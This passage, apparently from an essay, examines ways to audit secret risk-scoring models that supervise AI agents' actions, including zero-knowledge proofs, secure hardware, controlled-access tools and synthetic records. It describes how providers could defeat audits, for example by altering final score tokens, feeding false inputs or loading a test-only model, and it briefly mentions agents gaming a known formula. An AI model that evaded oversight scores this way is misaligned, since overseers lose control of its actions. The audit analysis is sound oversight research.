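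So the computation required is no longer a good reason to refuse such an audit, even though proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. A conventional statistical model with a few dozen inputs would require far less. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) use the audit of a financial risk model as their example in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, and conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand. For a continuous stream of decisions, they describe an arrangement that needs less computation, in which a random sample gets full proofs and a hash chain covers the rest.

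Input length is a harder limit. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a request can have at most 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a command and its destination, but a scoring model that reads the agent's whole session might need hundreds of times as many.

Liang and colleagues' method could help an auditor who wants to test a model on dangerous actions. The provider commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test cases, so the provider can't prepare the model for them. The provider then proves a single result, such as the model's average error over all the cases. The auditor learns that result without seeing any weights, but this method, like Waiwitlikhit and colleagues', reveals the model's architecture.

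### When the proof covers a slightly different model

Most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while companies usually run models with faster, rounded arithmetic. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can give different answers, so an honest provider might be unable to prove a reply that it really produced. The difference could matter near a threshold. If the live model gives 9.9% and the provable version gives 10.1%, the action runs without approval even though the proof shows that it should have waited. The provider could avoid this by using the whole-number version for the live scores too.

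Song's system checks the model as companies actually run it, by testing random pieces of the calculation and allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, it tolerates faulty work in just under half of the calculation and lets just under half of the output tokens break the declared rule for choosing them. Lowering both limits to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes made to the output after the full calculation. That exclusion is wrong for a risk score, because the score may be only one or two tokens at the end of a long answer, and a dishonest provider has reason to run the whole model and then change just those tokens.

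The auditor also has to trust the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve includes a slow reference checker and a fast one for daily use. The developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove the slow checker's central guarantee, and the fast checker agreed with the slow one on every test. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's own warning that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

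### Running tests where nobody can copy the model

Secure hardware avoids most of the cost of proofs. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. An audit with one would go like this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a test program and on what it may output.
2. The provider loads its encrypted model, and the auditor loads 200 dangerous test actions.
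3. The chip takes fingerprints of the program and the model and signs them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The program runs and releases only the agreed result, for instance that 12 of the 200 actions scored below 1%.
5. The auditor checks the signature, and checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one the provider published for its live model.

The provider doesn't see the test actions either, so the auditor can use them again. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes earlier work that ran AI safety tests in this way, so that nobody had to trust the testing organisation's computers or staff. People still have to trust the chip, which according to Song means trusting the manufacturer's keys, the chip's firmware and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from physical traces such as timing. If the auditor skips the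 last step, the provider can load a well-behaved model that no customer uses.

Software on ordinary machines can restrict access similarly. OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops tools that let outside researchers get answers to specific questions about a proprietary AI system without seeing or copying it. Typically the researcher writes the analysis using made-up data, the owner approves it and runs it on the real system, and the researcher receives only the result. Researchers have used OpenMined's tools in pilots with LinkedIn and Dailymotion, organised through the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism.

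The best evidence that secret data can be checked at scale without being made public comes from medicine. OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the health records of most people in England by sending code to the computers that hold the records. In 2020 a study on the platform examined risk factors for death from COVID-19 among 17 million adults, without the researchers taking away any patient's record. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code that researchers run, which would be a good rule for audits because outsiders could see which questions the auditor had asked. But an AI provider, unlike the NHS, has a particular interest in a favourable result. If it runs the auditor's code on its own machines, it could substitute a different model or log, and if it must approve each question, it can refuse those likely to produce unfavourable answers.

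### Releasing artificial records

A provider can also release data that imitate its real records. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a model treats two groups equally. The auditor says how many records it wants and which group to examine. The provider runs its model on internal data and attaches the predictions. It then either makes random changes to the records or trains a generator to produce synthetic ones. It releases the result once, and the auditor calculates the gap between the groups.

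The scheme addresses a problem for auditors who invent their own queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000. The share of people predicted to earn that much differed by only 0.01 between men and women. Auditors who tested the model on people from another state misjudged this difference by about 0.13 on average, and data from six of the states would have led them to the wrong conclusion about the model. An auditor who tests a risk score on invented actions faces the same danger, because the mix of actions may not resemble what the company's agents really do.

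They tested the scheme on two sets of US census data, covering 32,561 and 378,816 people. Synthetic records gave much more accurate estimates of three fairness measures than ordinary queries did, even with fairly small samples. But the comparison favored the synthetic records, because the ordinary auditor picked each characteristic at random from its possible values, which produces many implausible people.

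Synthetic data made racial gaps look smaller in the simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues. P2NIA probably did better because its generators deliberately preserve the relation between group, outcome and prediction. An auditor can therefore trust P2NIA's data only for the question the auditor announced beforehand.

The main results also used weak privacy protection. The setting $\epsilon$ limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any released result, by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mostly used $\epsilon = 10$, which allows a factor of about 22,000. In the version that adds random changes, a yes-or-no value stays true with probability

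$$p = \frac{e^\epsilon}{e^\epsilon + 1}$$

At $\epsilon = 10$, that changes about 4 of the 90,000 harm labels in the low tier, compared with about 24,000 at $\epsilon = 1$. The auditor knows $p$ and can correct for the average effect, but at $\epsilon = 1$ the corrected count of harmful actions would still have a standard error of about 290, which is too large to confidently tell 90 harmful actions from 450.

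P2NIA protects the people in the data but not the formula, because its records still pair inputs with predictions. It also relies on the company to attach its model's real predictions. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the predictions are real before the company disguises the records, but this would take more computation.

### A valid proof of a wrong score

Suppose an agent is about to delete 240 files, but the provider's software gives the scoring model a figure of 24. The committed model returns a score of 0.5%, and the deletion runs unattended. The provider can validly prove that the model produced this score from the input it received. The commitment matches, the log is unaltered and every check succeeds. Song also leaves out of scope whether information from outside tools is true, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues leave out manipulated training data. To catch the error, somebody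 has to compare the input with a record from the system that held the files.

Checking proofs can't reveal an action that was never logged, because that action has no proof. The customer can require a valid proof before an agent acts, but then every action has to wait, and a batch of 24 proofs takes FlashProve almost four minutes. An independent count of the actions afterwards takes longer to reveal missing entries but doesn't delay the work.

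A correctly calculated score can also be badly calibrated. If a formula gives every deletion a risk of 0.1%, the provider can prove that it applied the formula correctly, no matter how many databases are lost. The provider could also prove that it calculated a whole reliability table correctly from a committed log and a committed list of outcomes. But that proof would be valid even if the provider's staff had labelled 3 outcomes harmful where an independent reviewer would find 15.

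### Do these tools make secrecy respectable?

One objection to all four methods is that they help companies keep secrets they shouldn't have. A provider with a proof for every score can tell customers that it has been audited, and most of them won't know that the proof doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated. The provider also has considerable control over which statements it proves. Someone harmed by a score gets a certificate, which is little help in arguing that the formula gives too much weight to a recent move. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for years that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand, and SCHUFA's points table shows that a large company can publish such a model.

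Waiwitlikhit and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which the company has already refused to disclose its data. In their example, a copyright owner wants to know whether a model was trained on their work but can't make the company open its data. If no law requires disclosure and the two sides can't agree on an expert, the owner usually has to take the company's word unless the company provides a proof.

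That reply is strongest for scores used to supervise AI agents, because a proof lets an auditor check the scores without giving the agents a formula to game. It is much weaker for decisions about people, who need reasons they can dispute. A court that could order a lender to explain why it refused a loan shouldn't accept a proof that the score was calculated correctly instead. The reply also doesn't justify hiding how many actions did harm.
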